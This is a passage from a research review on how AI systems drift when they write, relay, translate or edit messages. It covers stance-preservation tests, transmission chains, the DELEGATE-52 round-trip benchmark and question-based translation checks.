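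The results for one proposition form a transition matrix, a table with a row for each assigned stance and a column for each stance the reader might choose. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that the reader chooses stance j when the writer received stance i. If every stance survived, the diagonal entries would all be 1 and the others 0. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal:

stance preservation rate = (T₁₁ + T₂₂ + T₃₃ + T₄₄ + T₅₅) / 5

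Liu and colleagues then average this rate over the 112 propositions. A reader that guessed at random would score 0.2.

Every entry off the diagonal belongs to one of five drift patterns. The last column gives each pattern's share of all results for GPT-5.4.

| Pattern | What happens | Share for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization | "Agree" becomes "agree strongly", or "disagree" becomes "disagree strongly" | .328 |
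| Moderation | A strong stance becomes the milder one on the same side | .002 |
| Moderation to neutral | Any other stance becomes neutral | .000 |
| Flipping | A stance becomes one on the opposite side | .018 |
| Deviation from neutrality | Neutral becomes agreement or disagreement | .059 |

These shares add up to .407, the fraction of GPT-5.4's results that drifted. The next table breaks the results down by the stance the writer received.

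| Assigned stance | Reader chose the same stance | Right side, wrong strength | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | .996 | .002 | .002 |
| Agree | .147 | .777 | .076 |
| Neutral | .703 | – | .297 |
| Disagree | .136 | .863 | .001 |
| Disagree strongly | .982 | .008 | .011 |
| Average | .593 | .330 | .077 |

The average preservation rate is (.996 + .147 + .703 + .136 + .982) / 5 = .593, but GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong views and almost always exaggerated mild ones.

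The average also gives the five stances equal weight, though senders may not hold them equally often. If 40% of senders agreed, 40% disagreed, 10% were neutral and 5% held each of the strong views, GPT-5.4's rate would be only 28%. A company choosing an email assistant should therefore look at the rates for the stances its staff usually hold, as well as the average.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

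The preservation rate counts "agree strongly" and "disagree strongly" as equally wrong readings of "agree". An evaluator who cares only about which side the sender is on could count any answer on that side as preserved, and require neutral to stay neutral. GPT-5.4's score then rises from .593 to .593 + .328 + .002 = .923. Random guessing would score .36 under this rule.

| Model | Exact stance | Right side | Polarization | Flipping |
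|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .686 | .954 | .244 | .005 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .683 | .888 | .191 | .069 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | .673 | .852 | .122 | .078 |
| GPT-5.4 | .593 | .923 | .328 | .018 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .570 | .838 | .246 | .097 |
| Qwen3-A3B | .545 | .826 | .216 | .052 |
| gemma-3n-E4B | .519 | .725 | .165 | .178 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .514 | .773 | .174 | .103 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | .438 | .683 | .158 | .180 |

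No model recovered the exact stance more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 moves from fourth place to second under the more lenient rule because nearly all its errors concern strength. Llama-4-Maverick preserves mild stances much better than GPT-5.4, with rates of .674 for "agree" and .642 for "disagree", but it reverses 34% of the "disagree strongly" cases. GPT-5.4 is therefore the better choice for counting votes for and against a proposal. Llama-4-Maverick might be preferable for finding out how strongly each person feels when views are mild, but it isn't reliable for strong opposition.

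Polarization was more common than moderation in all nine models. If the readers had simply found the strength of a view hard to judge, they should have made both errors at similar rates. The imbalance suggests that either the writers or the readers exaggerate mild views.

### Attempts to reduce the drift

Liu and colleagues first tried several remedies on GPT-4o-mini, whose default rate was .570. Reversing the order of the options gave .584, and averaging five readings with the options shuffled gave .569. Showing the model three worked examples gave .573. They also tried "reflection", which asked the model to check the argument against the assigned stance and the chosen answer against the argument. This gave .586.

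Another remedy, called assertion, had the reader choose the stance in words before giving a letter. The paper's text lists assertion's score as .589, but the five success rates in the appendix average .559, slightly below the default. Flipping rose from .097 to .169.

Randomness in the reader's choice wasn't the problem either. When the researchers counted only the reader's most probable answer, the rate was .571.

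They then tried three versions of reflection on GPT-5.4 in May and June 2026. In the second, they instructed the model to take the viewpoint of an impartial reviewer. In the third, they kept that instruction and raised the reasoning effort to medium.

| GPT-5.4 set-up | Exact stance | Right side | Polarization | Flipping | Neutral preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | .593 | .923 | .328 | .018 | .703 |
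| Reflection | .613 | .898 | .283 | .042 | .699 |
| Impartial reviewer | .637 | .880 | .240 | .063 | .721 |
| Impartial reviewer, medium reasoning | .775 | .913 | .119 | .008 | .607 |

The last set-up was the best at recovering the exact stance, raising the rate for "agree" from .147 to .722 and for "disagree" from .136 to .666. Under the lenient rule, however, it scored slightly below the default because more neutral arguments ended up as opinions, so the default would have served a neutral sender better.

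Reflection without extra reasoning had a worse side effect, because it reduced exaggeration partly by turning agreement into disagreement. With the impartial-reviewer instruction, a quarter of the "agree" cases ended up on the disagree side, compared with 8% by default. The preservation rate alone would have made this look like an improvement.

The researchers raised the reasoning effort for the writer and the reader together, so the result doesn't show which of them benefited. They also didn't test medium reasoning without the reviewer instruction. A sender usually controls only the writing tool and a recipient only the reading tool, so a test that changes one at a time would be more useful to both. None of these runs included GPT-5.6 Luna or any later model.

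### Nine people read the same arguments

To find out whether the writer or the reader caused the drift, Liu and colleagues gave nine people 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each assigned stance. Each person chose a stance for every argument without help from AI, which took about four hours. The most common choice for each argument became the reference.

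The errors in the "agree" cases came from the writing. People read all 20 of those arguments as disagreement. In one of them, GPT-5.4 wrote that "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully", and no reader could have recovered the assigned stance from that.

The errors on "disagree" arguments came from GPT-5.4's reading. A majority of people identified the assigned stance in all 20 arguments, but GPT-5.4 read every one as "disagree strongly". The errors on neutral arguments came from both the writing and the reading. A majority of people judged 5 of the 20 arguments to be one-sided as written, and GPT-5.4 differed from the majority on 13.

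Individual people chose the majority's stance 74.3% of the time, compared with 47.2% for GPT-5.4. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because each person's own choice helped decide the majority, so comparing each person with the other eight would be fairer. The gap is large enough that GPT-5.4 probably read these arguments less accurately than the people did, but one proposition isn't enough to establish how it compares with people in general.

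This proposition is also unusual. GPT-5.4 reversed all 20 of its "agree" cases, compared with only 7.6% of "agree" cases across all 112 propositions. The researchers noticed that reversals often occurred with propositions about banning something, and that models sometimes mistook cautious support for opposition, but they didn't test either explanation. An AI writer might also handle a proposition about abandoning AI differently from other propositions.

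### Is perfect recovery a fair standard?

A score of 1 requires the reader to tell "agree" from "agree strongly" every time, which is difficult because the prompt doesn't define the difference and forbids the writer to name the stance. A 100-word argument for a fuel tax may list the same benefits whether its author mildly supports the tax or campaigns for it. In ordinary conversation, the sender could say "I'm slightly in favour".

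People also disagree about stance and strength. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 15. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels. Judging small differences in strength is harder still. For *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing* (2014), online workers decided whether a revised sentence made a stronger or weaker statement than the original. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.242, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

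Perfect recovery is therefore too strict a standard for a single reader. But the two strengths can be told apart. In the nine-person study, the majority correctly separated "disagree" from "disagree strongly" in 39 of 40 arguments. GPT-5.4 had put the difference into the text but then failed to detect it. Its score improved with more reasoning, which also shows that .593 was well below what the task allows.

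A fairer target for the models would be the score people get when they do both the writing and the reading. Researchers could measure this by giving human writers the same propositions, stances and word limit, and having other people read the arguments. They could also define the labels, for example by saying that someone who agrees strongly would support the proposal even if it required considerable sacrifice. If the models' scores rose sharply with clear definitions, much of the apparent exaggeration would be due to vague labels.

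An error in the strength of a preference won't matter to a manager who only wants to know whether an engineer favours delaying a shipment, but it can matter if the client is pressing for early delivery. An engineer who would "prefer to wait, if it's all the same to the client" may come across as insisting on the delay, and the manager may then turn down a request the engineer would gladly have accepted.

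## What is lost when a message passes through many AI systems

The stance tests passed a message through two model calls, one to write it and one to read it. A real message can pass through more than two. For example, an assistant drafts the engineer's email, the manager's email service condenses it, and another AI system copies the summary into a weekly report. Researchers study such routes with transmission chains, which work like the game of telephone. The first system gets a text and an instruction, and writes a new version. Each later system gets only the previous system's version and the same instruction. Because of the data-processing inequality, later systems can't recover what an earlier one dropped except by guessing.

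Psychologists have long studied how people retell stories by passing them along a chain of people, and Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932) is a classic source. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), an early version with language models, tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts. It found that small biases could build up until texts drifted towards common end states, called attractors.

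### A news story passed on 100 times

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran 100-step chains in which Gemini 3 Flash performed every step. One text was an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. They listed 26 content units in it, including names, dates, amounts, quotations and hedges (words that express doubt or caution, such as "likely"), and ran the chain 100 times.

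On average, 8.8 of the 26 units (34%) survived. Nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps, and the count then settled at about nine. The early loss is equivalent to losing about 5% of the remaining units at each step, a rate that would have left almost nothing after 100 steps. Instead, the story shrank to a summary of about 50 words that the model could pass on with little further loss. An average over all 100 steps therefore greatly understates the rate of loss in the first 20.

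| Kind of unit | Share surviving 100 steps | Steps until half had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 100% | More than 100 |
| Organisation, money, quantities | 50% or more | More than 100 |
| Dates, vote count, people's names | 25–50% | 7–57 |
| Percentages, quotations, claims, hedges, duration | Under 25% | 1–3 |

Hedges and claims had the shortest half-life, at one step. If the engineer's message lost information at the same rate as this story, "I'm not sure" would have about an even chance of surviving one relay.

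Some of these categories are very small, though, as the story contains only one place, one organisation, one sum of money, one vote count and one duration. The place is Riverside, the city that owns the libraries. It may have lasted because the story makes little sense without it, whereas a town mentioned in passing might disappear at once.

After the last step, Ghafouri and Ferrara had the model rewrite the text for a human reader. This restored almost nothing, as the average number of units was 8.7 before the rewrite and 8.8 after. The embedding similarity between the original and the text at the end of the chain was still about 0.78, a score that barely reflects the loss of two-thirds of the units.

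Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model deletes information without replacing it. The final texts printed in their appendix contradict this. In one, the library work starts in "January 2024", although the original story gives no year. The same text includes a warning of library budget overruns "of up to 40%". In the original, 40% was the overrun on an earlier parks project, cited by a councilman who opposed the library plan. Under lenient scoring of units, both January and the 40% would still count as preserved.

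A post about changing jobs was distorted more. Its author was moving to Seattle and gave March 15 as the last day at the old job. The final version makes March 15 the start date of the new job and adds an invented search for housing in three named areas close to light rail.

### Certainty, disagreement and emotion

To see what happens to a sender's confidence, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely tentative to absolutely certain. The texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 (highly hedged) to 10 (extremely assertive). After 100 steps, they all scored close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60, so a recipient could barely have told whether the sender had been doubtful or sure.

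The AI systems made some messages sound more certain and others less. The three strongest texts lost an average of 2.27 points, while the two most hedged gained 1.70. By contrast, GPT-5.4 turned mild views into strong ones in the stance tests, but there it had to argue for a position, whereas here it only had to pass information on.

Disagreement between people also faded. Another text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data, and on average only 0.91 of them survived. The method probably exaggerates this loss, because a view counted as present only if at least two of its keywords remained, and a good paraphrase could fail that test. But a model judge also found that the texts increasingly presented an analytical framework instead of people's views. One final version lists trade-offs such as "Utility vs. Security" and attributes neither side to anyone. If the same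 thing happened to the engineer's message, Priya's suspicion of the seal and the engineer's doubt about it might become "seal integrity versus other causes", and the manager wouldn't know whom to ask.

Arguments can also be reduced to their labels. A 273-word text gave four arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The final version that people read named all four as "pillars" but included none of the reasoning behind them.

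The final call, which rewrote the posts for a human reader, changed the emotion of anxious and angry posts more than the 100 calls before it. At the end of the chain, a model judge still classed 96% of the anxious posts as anxious. After the final rewrite, this fell to 27%, and the judge classed most of the others as hopeful. The judge had to pick one of five emotions and couldn't answer "neutral", so some of the posts it classed as hopeful may have been neutral. However, the anxious posts' average tone also rose from 2.55 to 5.14 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. An evaluator who checked only the messages between AI systems would have missed this change. Disgust and hope faded earlier. After 100 steps, the judge classed only 4% of the disgusted posts as disgusted and 32% of the hopeful ones as hopeful.

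### What people understood from the final versions

For each kind of text, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people to read either an original or a version that had been through the chain and the final rewrite. On four factual questions about the library story, readers of the original answered 81% correctly, and readers of the final version answered 42% correctly.

The answers to individual questions explain the fall. Most readers of the final version knew the size of the investment (78%) and the level of public support (88%), which were both in their text. Almost none knew how many jobs the project would create (2%) or which councilman had criticised the timetable (1%), because the text no longer contained either fact. Their scores therefore mostly reflect what the chain had removed. Readers also seem to have sensed that something was missing, since they rated the final version 2.86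 out of 7 for giving them enough information to form an opinion, compared with 3.49 for the original.

For the sweetener texts, ratings of the author's credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 when the original was hedged and from 3.42 to 4.31 when it was assertive. But the originals were oddly written. The hedged one says it is "perhaps theoretically possible to view artificial sweeteners as vague alternatives to sugar", and almost any edit would improve that. The final version also begins "Recent research suggests", where the original mentioned only "scattered observations", so some of the extra credibility may come from the model inventing better evidence.

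Ghafouri and Ferrara also describe the transmitted texts as more polished, although none of their survey questions covered polish. The fall in recall and the rise in credibility make it plausible that a relayed message can leave people less informed and more trusting, but the two were measured on different texts. Readers rated the emotional posts as less genuine after the chain, and the rating for the most intense one fell from 6.02 to 4.74.

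### How much of the loss was obedience?

At every step, the model was told to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent", so a model that leaves out a parks project from 2019 is following its instructions. After 100 rounds of summarizing, the nine units that remain are roughly those the model treats as essential. This is a reasonable test of a tool that condenses messages, but a much weaker test of whether a model can deliver a message whole when asked to.

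*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that use language models to imitate groups of people, tests the effect of a few words in the instruction. It repeats an earlier telephone game with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 texts and chains of 15 steps. The earlier game told each model to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the messages' embedding similarity to the original text fell significantly faster. In a third set of chains, which told models to be as inaccurate as possible, the decline didn't differ significantly from that in the chains with no instruction about accuracy (p = 0.079), but this result is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to show that the two were the same.

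*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the accuracy instruction as a flaw, because researchers studying how rumours spread among people shouldn't tell their simulated people to be careful. The designer of an AI intermediary can draw a more practical lesson, which is to keep the instruction.

*Lost Before Translation* is also limited in how far its numbers apply elsewhere. Each result rests on between one and ten texts, and every chain used Gemini 3 Flash at a temperature of 1. Running a chain 100 times gives a precise measure of how the model treats one library story, but not of how it treats others. Few messages will also pass through as many as 100 systems. When one AI drafts an email and another summarises it, the first two steps matter far more than the attractor at the end of a long chain.

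### Chains of translations

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times, and instructed them to preserve all of the original meaning. They took 150 texts from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news) and mainly used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

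Meaning still drifted. In one news item that went through Thai, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell from the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round trip, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it. The figure of 50,000 survived throughout, so a unit count that looked only for the number would have found no error.

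Mohamed and colleagues scored accuracy by splitting each version into separate facts and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check whether the original supported them. This measures precision, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara measured recall in the library story, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared.

Passing text through French, German or Dutch did the least damage, and passing it through Thai did the most. On news articles, accuracy fell roughly four to five times as steeply through Thai as through French with both models. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that models distort a language more when their training data included less of it. The languages that did well are also the ones most like English, so the experiment can't show whether training data or similarity to English explains the difference.

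Longer circuits were worse. When each round passed through two to four other languages and switched between models at random, the original supported only about 5–8% of the facts in the resulting text after ten rounds. Mixing models had no consistent effect. Llama and Mistral together did worse than either alone through French, but through Thai they did better than Mistral alone and worse than Llama alone. Knowing how two products perform separately is therefore not enough to safely predict how they will perform together.

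Lower temperatures and stricter prompts both reduced the drift in smaller tests with Llama and 30 news articles. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two round trips through French and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. The model preserved more with the strictest prompt, which told it not to add, omit or modify any details, than with a bare request to translate.

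Telling a model to preserve everything doesn't guarantee that it will. In a separate test, the models were told to rephrase English texts while "preserving all the original meaning", and the texts' accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were all released by 2024, so these rates of decline don't describe current systems.

### When a capable model has to pass on everything

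*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) used messages much closer to the engineer's. Each was a work handover with twelve facts, such as the person responsible for a task, the number of items, the deadline and what nobody should do. The handover passed through six steps, and each model had to reissue it in full.

A strong commercial model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in all five message formats. It kept every fact when it used plain prose and was told to convey all the facts and keep names, numbers and codes word for word. Most of the losses came at the first step, when the model converted the original into the required format. Asking each model to analyse the handover before passing it on made messages 24–53% longer but changed recall by less than two percentage points.

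A much weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept only 61–82% after six steps, and the best format depended partly on the length of the chain.

| Format, with the weak model | Facts kept after one step | Facts kept after six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with the instruction to keep every fact | 96% | 82% |
| Record with six fixed fields | 80% | 75% |
| Short lines of subject, relation and object | 82% | 61% |

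The fixed record lost a lot of information in the first step, probably because fitting prose into its fields is hard for a small model, but it kept most of what remained after that. It ranked fourth of the five formats after one step and second after six, so a designer who tested only one step would underrate it for longer chains.

Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. In some of the weak model's chains, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step. Three steps later, the wrong name was still there in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format. A chain can therefore score very well from one step to the next and still deliver an early error.

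The 97% here and the 34% for the library story came from different models, texts and chain lengths as well as different instructions, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Zeng's twelve facts included no doubts, opinions or quotations, which were among the units that the library story lost fastest. Giving the same model the same story with each instruction would show how much of the loss came from the model following its instruction.

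### Summaries of summaries

Some chains can't pass everything on because space is limited. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of the damage comes from the limit itself and how much from repeated compression. The models included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are far more capable than those in the translation chains.

Eight agents played a small text game with hidden rules, one after another, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. The designers could state all the rules within that limit, so the notes had enough room. Liu then changed what the agents could read. The figures below are for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where the ordinary notes lost the most.

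| What the agents could read | Average score out of 5 in the last four games |
|---|---|
| Player: the last note. Writer: that note and one game | 1.65 |
| Player: the last note. Writer: the record of every game so far | 3.47 |
| Player: the record of every earlier game, with no notes | 4.29 |
| One agent plays all eight games and remembers them | 4.24 |

Letting the writer of each note see the full record recovered 70% of the loss (82% for GPT-6 Astra), even though the next player still got only 300 characters. Changing the instructions had very little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol's scores, whether it was asked to revise the previous note or to list what it had confirmed and ruled out.

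The agents had to work out the rules for themselves, so part of the loss was knowledge that no single agent had yet reached. An engineer's email is complete from the start, so the size of the effect may be different. The remedy still applies. A second AI system summarising a conversation should work from the original emails rather than the first system's summary, so that the result doesn't depend on the weakest early step in the chain.

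### What a chain test should report

Studies should report the exact wording of the instruction with every result, because asking a model to pass on "the important parts" is a different task from asking it to pass on "every fact". Testing both instructions would be better still. If a model keeps the engineer's exception when asked for every fact but drops it when asked for the important parts, the designer can fix the problem by changing the prompt. If the model drops the exception both times, the designer needs a different model.

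Researchers should report the length of a chain in model calls. One round of Mohamed and colleagues' translations took between two and five calls, so "ten iterations" could mean anywhere from 20 to 50 calls. Researchers should also report the model, version and temperature at each step, because the same chain can behave very differently with another model or a mixture of models.

A single similarity score is not enough. The report should list the units, the kind of each, and the number of messages they came from, and it should count additions and alterations as well as omissions. A similarity score or a count of omissions could miss the error in the library story, where the 40% figure reached the reader attached to the wrong project.

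Scores after the first, second and third calls are the most useful for an AI intermediary, and the call that prepares the text for a person needs its own score. Short chains also make it possible to test more messages. Ghafouri and Ferrara used 10,000 calls to send one library story through 100 steps 100 times. The same number of calls could send more than 3,300 different messages through three steps each.

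## Checking fidelity without a correct version to compare

Researchers can score an AI intermediary against a reference because they chose the message or had someone list its contents. People who use such a system seldom have a reference. Suppose the shipping manager reads only Spanish and an AI translates the engineer's message. The engineer can't read the translation, and nobody has written a correct Spanish version to compare it with. If one existed, the engineer would send it instead of using the AI. In other cases, the sender could judge the final text but never sees it, as when the manager's email service summarizes a long message.

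Translation researchers call this problem quality estimation, which means judging a translation against the original alone. They use two methods that also suit other kinds of AI intermediary. A round trip turns the output back into its original form, so the sender can compare two texts in a language they know. A question test compares answers drawn from the sender's text with answers to the same questions drawn from the AI's version.

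Both methods treat the sender's own words as correct, so neither can catch a slip of the tongue.

### How DELEGATE-52 uses round trips

An evaluator runs a round trip in three steps:

1. Give the AI a text, s, with an instruction to change it. The result is t.
2. In a new session, give the AI t with the opposite instruction. The result is ŝ.
3. Compare ŝ with s.

A perfect system would return the original, so the evaluator doesn't need to know what t should look like. The translation chains that Mohamed and colleagues ran work the same way.

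*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) applied the idea to office work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. It has 310 sets of real documents, each with five to ten reversible editing tasks. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. Some edits would normally destroy information. When a task involves reordering sections, for example, the instructions require the model to record the original order in a separate file.

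Comparing the texts word by word would penalise harmless rewording, and general-purpose similarity scores miss many serious errors, so Laban and colleagues wrote a parser for each domain. A parser is a program that breaks a document into its parts. For a recipe, these are the ingredients with their quantities, the steps and the tips, and the score is

similarity = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

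Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does. The method is much like scoring weighted content units, except that a program does the matching.

Each model made ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, with a further 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant files in view. The reconstruction score after k interactions compares the original with the document that k/2 round trips have produced:

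RS@k = similarity(s, ŝ after k/2 round trips)

The 19 models lost about half of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, keeping 80.9% after 20 interactions. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it keeps at least 98%, and Gemini reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the only domain where most models (17 of the 19) reached it.

### From two interactions to twenty

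Every model lost less over ten round trips than it would have if each trip had removed the same share of what remained as the first trip did. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip. At that rate it would have kept about 56% after ten (0.943¹⁰), but it kept 71.5%.

| Model | Kept after 2 interactions | After 20, if loss were constant | Kept after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
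| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | under 1% | 14.7% |

This is partly because the tasks repeat. Most sets of documents have fewer than ten tasks, so later round trips reuse earlier tasks, and a model does less new damage when it repeats an edit. In a separate test with one set of documents per domain, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% after doing the same task ten times, compared with 66.9% when the tasks rotated.

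The losses are also uneven. About 81% of GPT-5.4's losses came from single round trips that lowered a document's score by at least ten points, and 45% of its runs had no such drop. When some documents lose much more than others, the average score falls quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, if half the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 11.4% of their remaining score on every round trip, the average would be 94.3% after one round trip and 65% after ten.

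A high average can come from many nearly intact documents and a few badly damaged ones. Most of GPT-5.4's documents came through the first round trip with little or no damage, but about one in seven lost ten points or more. A sender with one important message needs to know the chance of a serious failure, which the average doesn't show.

Short tests are also a poor guide to how models rank over long use. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20. The loss slowed but didn't stop. GPT-5.4's score was below 60% after 100 interactions and still falling, whereas one-way transmission chains can settle on a short text that changes little.

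### What document editing can show about messages

DELEGATE-52 tests whether a model keeps the content of a text while reorganising it, which is close to what an AI intermediary does at the representation stage. An evaluator could have the AI turn the engineer's message into a structured record and then, in a new session, turn the record back into a message. Any condition missing from the record would also be missing from the rebuilt message, unless the AI guessed it.

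The benchmark also gives some indication of which errors to expect. Laban and colleagues counted the parts of each document, such as ingredients, before and after editing. Missing parts accounted for 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The rest of the loss came from parts that were present but wrong. Counting can misclassify errors, because a model that drops one ingredient and invents another leaves the count unchanged. Even so, the results suggest that checking for missing parts will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

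Longer documents also lose more. In a test with five kinds of document, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens after 20 interactions, but only 59.9% of those ten times as long. Most emails are shorter than 1,000 tokens, so they may lose less than the documents in the main results. But they are also mostly ordinary prose, which GPT-5.2 damaged more than repetitive, highly structured text.

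Laban and colleagues left communication tasks out of DELEGATE-52, so none of its scores measures whether a recipient would understand a request or notice a doubt. The method also can't test edits that have no unique inverse. Many drafts could lead to the same polished email, so no instruction can reliably recover the one the sender wrote. A summary can't be reversed either, because it deliberately leaves information out. Polishing and summarising are two of the main things people ask an AI to do with messages, and DELEGATE-52 provides little direct evidence about either.

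A good round-trip score doesn't show that the AI did what it was told, because a model that returned the text unchanged both times would score 100%. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 12,409 editing steps. The models attempted at least part of the task in 94% of the steps, so they rarely just copied the text. But in 17% of the steps they attempted only part of the task. A partial edit is probably easier to undo, so the published scores may be somewhat too high.

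The benchmark *WordEval* (2026) avoids this problem by checking the edited Word document directly. Many of the eight AI systems it tested still struggled with single edits. But a direct check requires the evaluator to define the correct result in advance, which a round trip is meant to avoid.

The DELEGATE-52 scores describe models available by April 2026. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o kept 14.7%, and 16 months later GPT-5.4 kept 71.5%. Given that pace, models released since may do considerably better.

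### From back-translation to questions

In back-translation, an AI translates the Spanish message back into English, and the engineer compares the result with the original. This is simple, but the engineer has to read closely enough to notice that "unless" has become "if".

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, use questions to make such differences easier to see. Their system works on one sentence at a time:

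1. GPT-4o lists the separate facts in the original sentence, and a second model removes any that contradict it.
2. Llama 3 70B writes questions based on the sentence and the facts, usually three or four.
3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
4. Llama answers every question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation.
5. The system compares each pair of answers.

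The last step can produce a table for the sender to read or a single score:

AskQE = (1/N) Σ D(Aᵢ, Bᵢ)

N is the number of questions, Aᵢ is the answer from the original, Bᵢ is the answer from the back-translation, and D measures how similar they are. Ki and colleagues also tried answering from the foreign text directly, but this was worse at separating minor errors from critical ones in all five languages they tested.

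Suppose the engineer's message comes back from Spanish as "Three of 40 units failed. I suspect the seal, but I'm not sure. Please hold the shipment until Thursday if the client objects." The questions might be these:

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| How many units failed? | Three of 40 | Three of 40 |
| What does the engineer suspect? | The seal | The seal |
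| Is the engineer sure? | No | No |
| What is the engineer asking for? | A hold | A hold |
| When would the hold end? | Thursday | Thursday |
| What if the client objects before then? | Ship it | Hold it |

The error is easy to see in the last row, but the score is less helpful. If D requires an exact match, the score is 5/6, or 83%. If D measures word overlap, "Ship it" and "Hold it" count as half a match, and the score rises to 5.5/6, or 92%, even though the message could make the manager do the opposite of what the engineer wants. The table, or at least the rows that differ, is therefore more useful to a sender than the score.

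### How often errors stay visible

Both the engineer's reading and the questions depend on errors still being visible after the message is translated back into English. To measure how often they are, Ki and colleagues had GPT-4o insert small errors into correct translations of English texts about COVID-19. They then used Google Translate to turn each sentence back into English and asked GPT-4 whether the error was still identifiable. Averaged over Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese, GPT-4 could still identify 87.8% of harmful additions, 86.6% of omissions and 90.2% of alterations.

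Back-translation hid roughly one critical error in eight. A sender would probably miss more, because GPT-4 saw the correct and faulty translations as well as the back-translation. The errors were also artificial, usually a word or two changed in an otherwise good sentence. The test didn't measure how often a correct translation looks wrong when translated back.

Errors that translation systems make by themselves were harder to detect. Ki and colleagues scored 5,216 translations of biomedical sentences in which professional translators had marked the errors. The average AskQE score, using word overlap, was 0.736 for the translations with the mildest problems and 0.688 for those with critical errors. With such a small gap, the score for one translated sentence is little help in deciding whether that sentence is safe to send.

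AskQE also turned the scores into decisions to accept or reject each translation. These decisions agreed with the translators' annotations 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best rival method. A much cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if more than five pairs of answers differed, did nearly as well, at 74.2%. The system asked an average of 3.4 questions per sentence, so this rule can't have rejected many translations. Most of the translations were probably acceptable, in which case a system that approved everything would also have scored well.

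### Choosing what to check

Someone with hundreds of translations and little time could use back-translation to decide which to send to a bilingual reader. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3 translated 15,493 passages into English. GPT-5.5 then translated a sample of 3,000 of these translations back into Pali, and software measured how much of the wording matched the original.

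Metzger then asked how many of the sample's 207 major errors a reader would find by checking only the 20% of translations that each method rated riskiest.

| How the translations were ranked | Major errors found |
|---|---|
| Loss of wording after back-translation | 67.1% |
| Rare source wording and disagreement with other models' translations | 71.0% |
| The two methods above combined | 72.5% |
| Quality scores from models similar to the translators | 79.2% |
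| Quality scores from stronger models | 94.7% |

Checking 20% of the translations at random would find about 20% of the errors, so back-translation clearly helps. But it found only 11 major errors that the simpler ranking in the second row missed. About three-quarters of the translations it flagged had no major error, so the reader would spend most of the time on text that was right or nearly right.

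The 94.7% is probably too high. The stronger models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had also decided earlier which translations contained major errors, with a published English translation to help them, so they may have been agreeing with their own judgments. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations by hand. Against those labels, the stronger models' scores still separated major errors from the rest well, at 0.924 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though this was lower than the 0.970 they achieved against their own labels.

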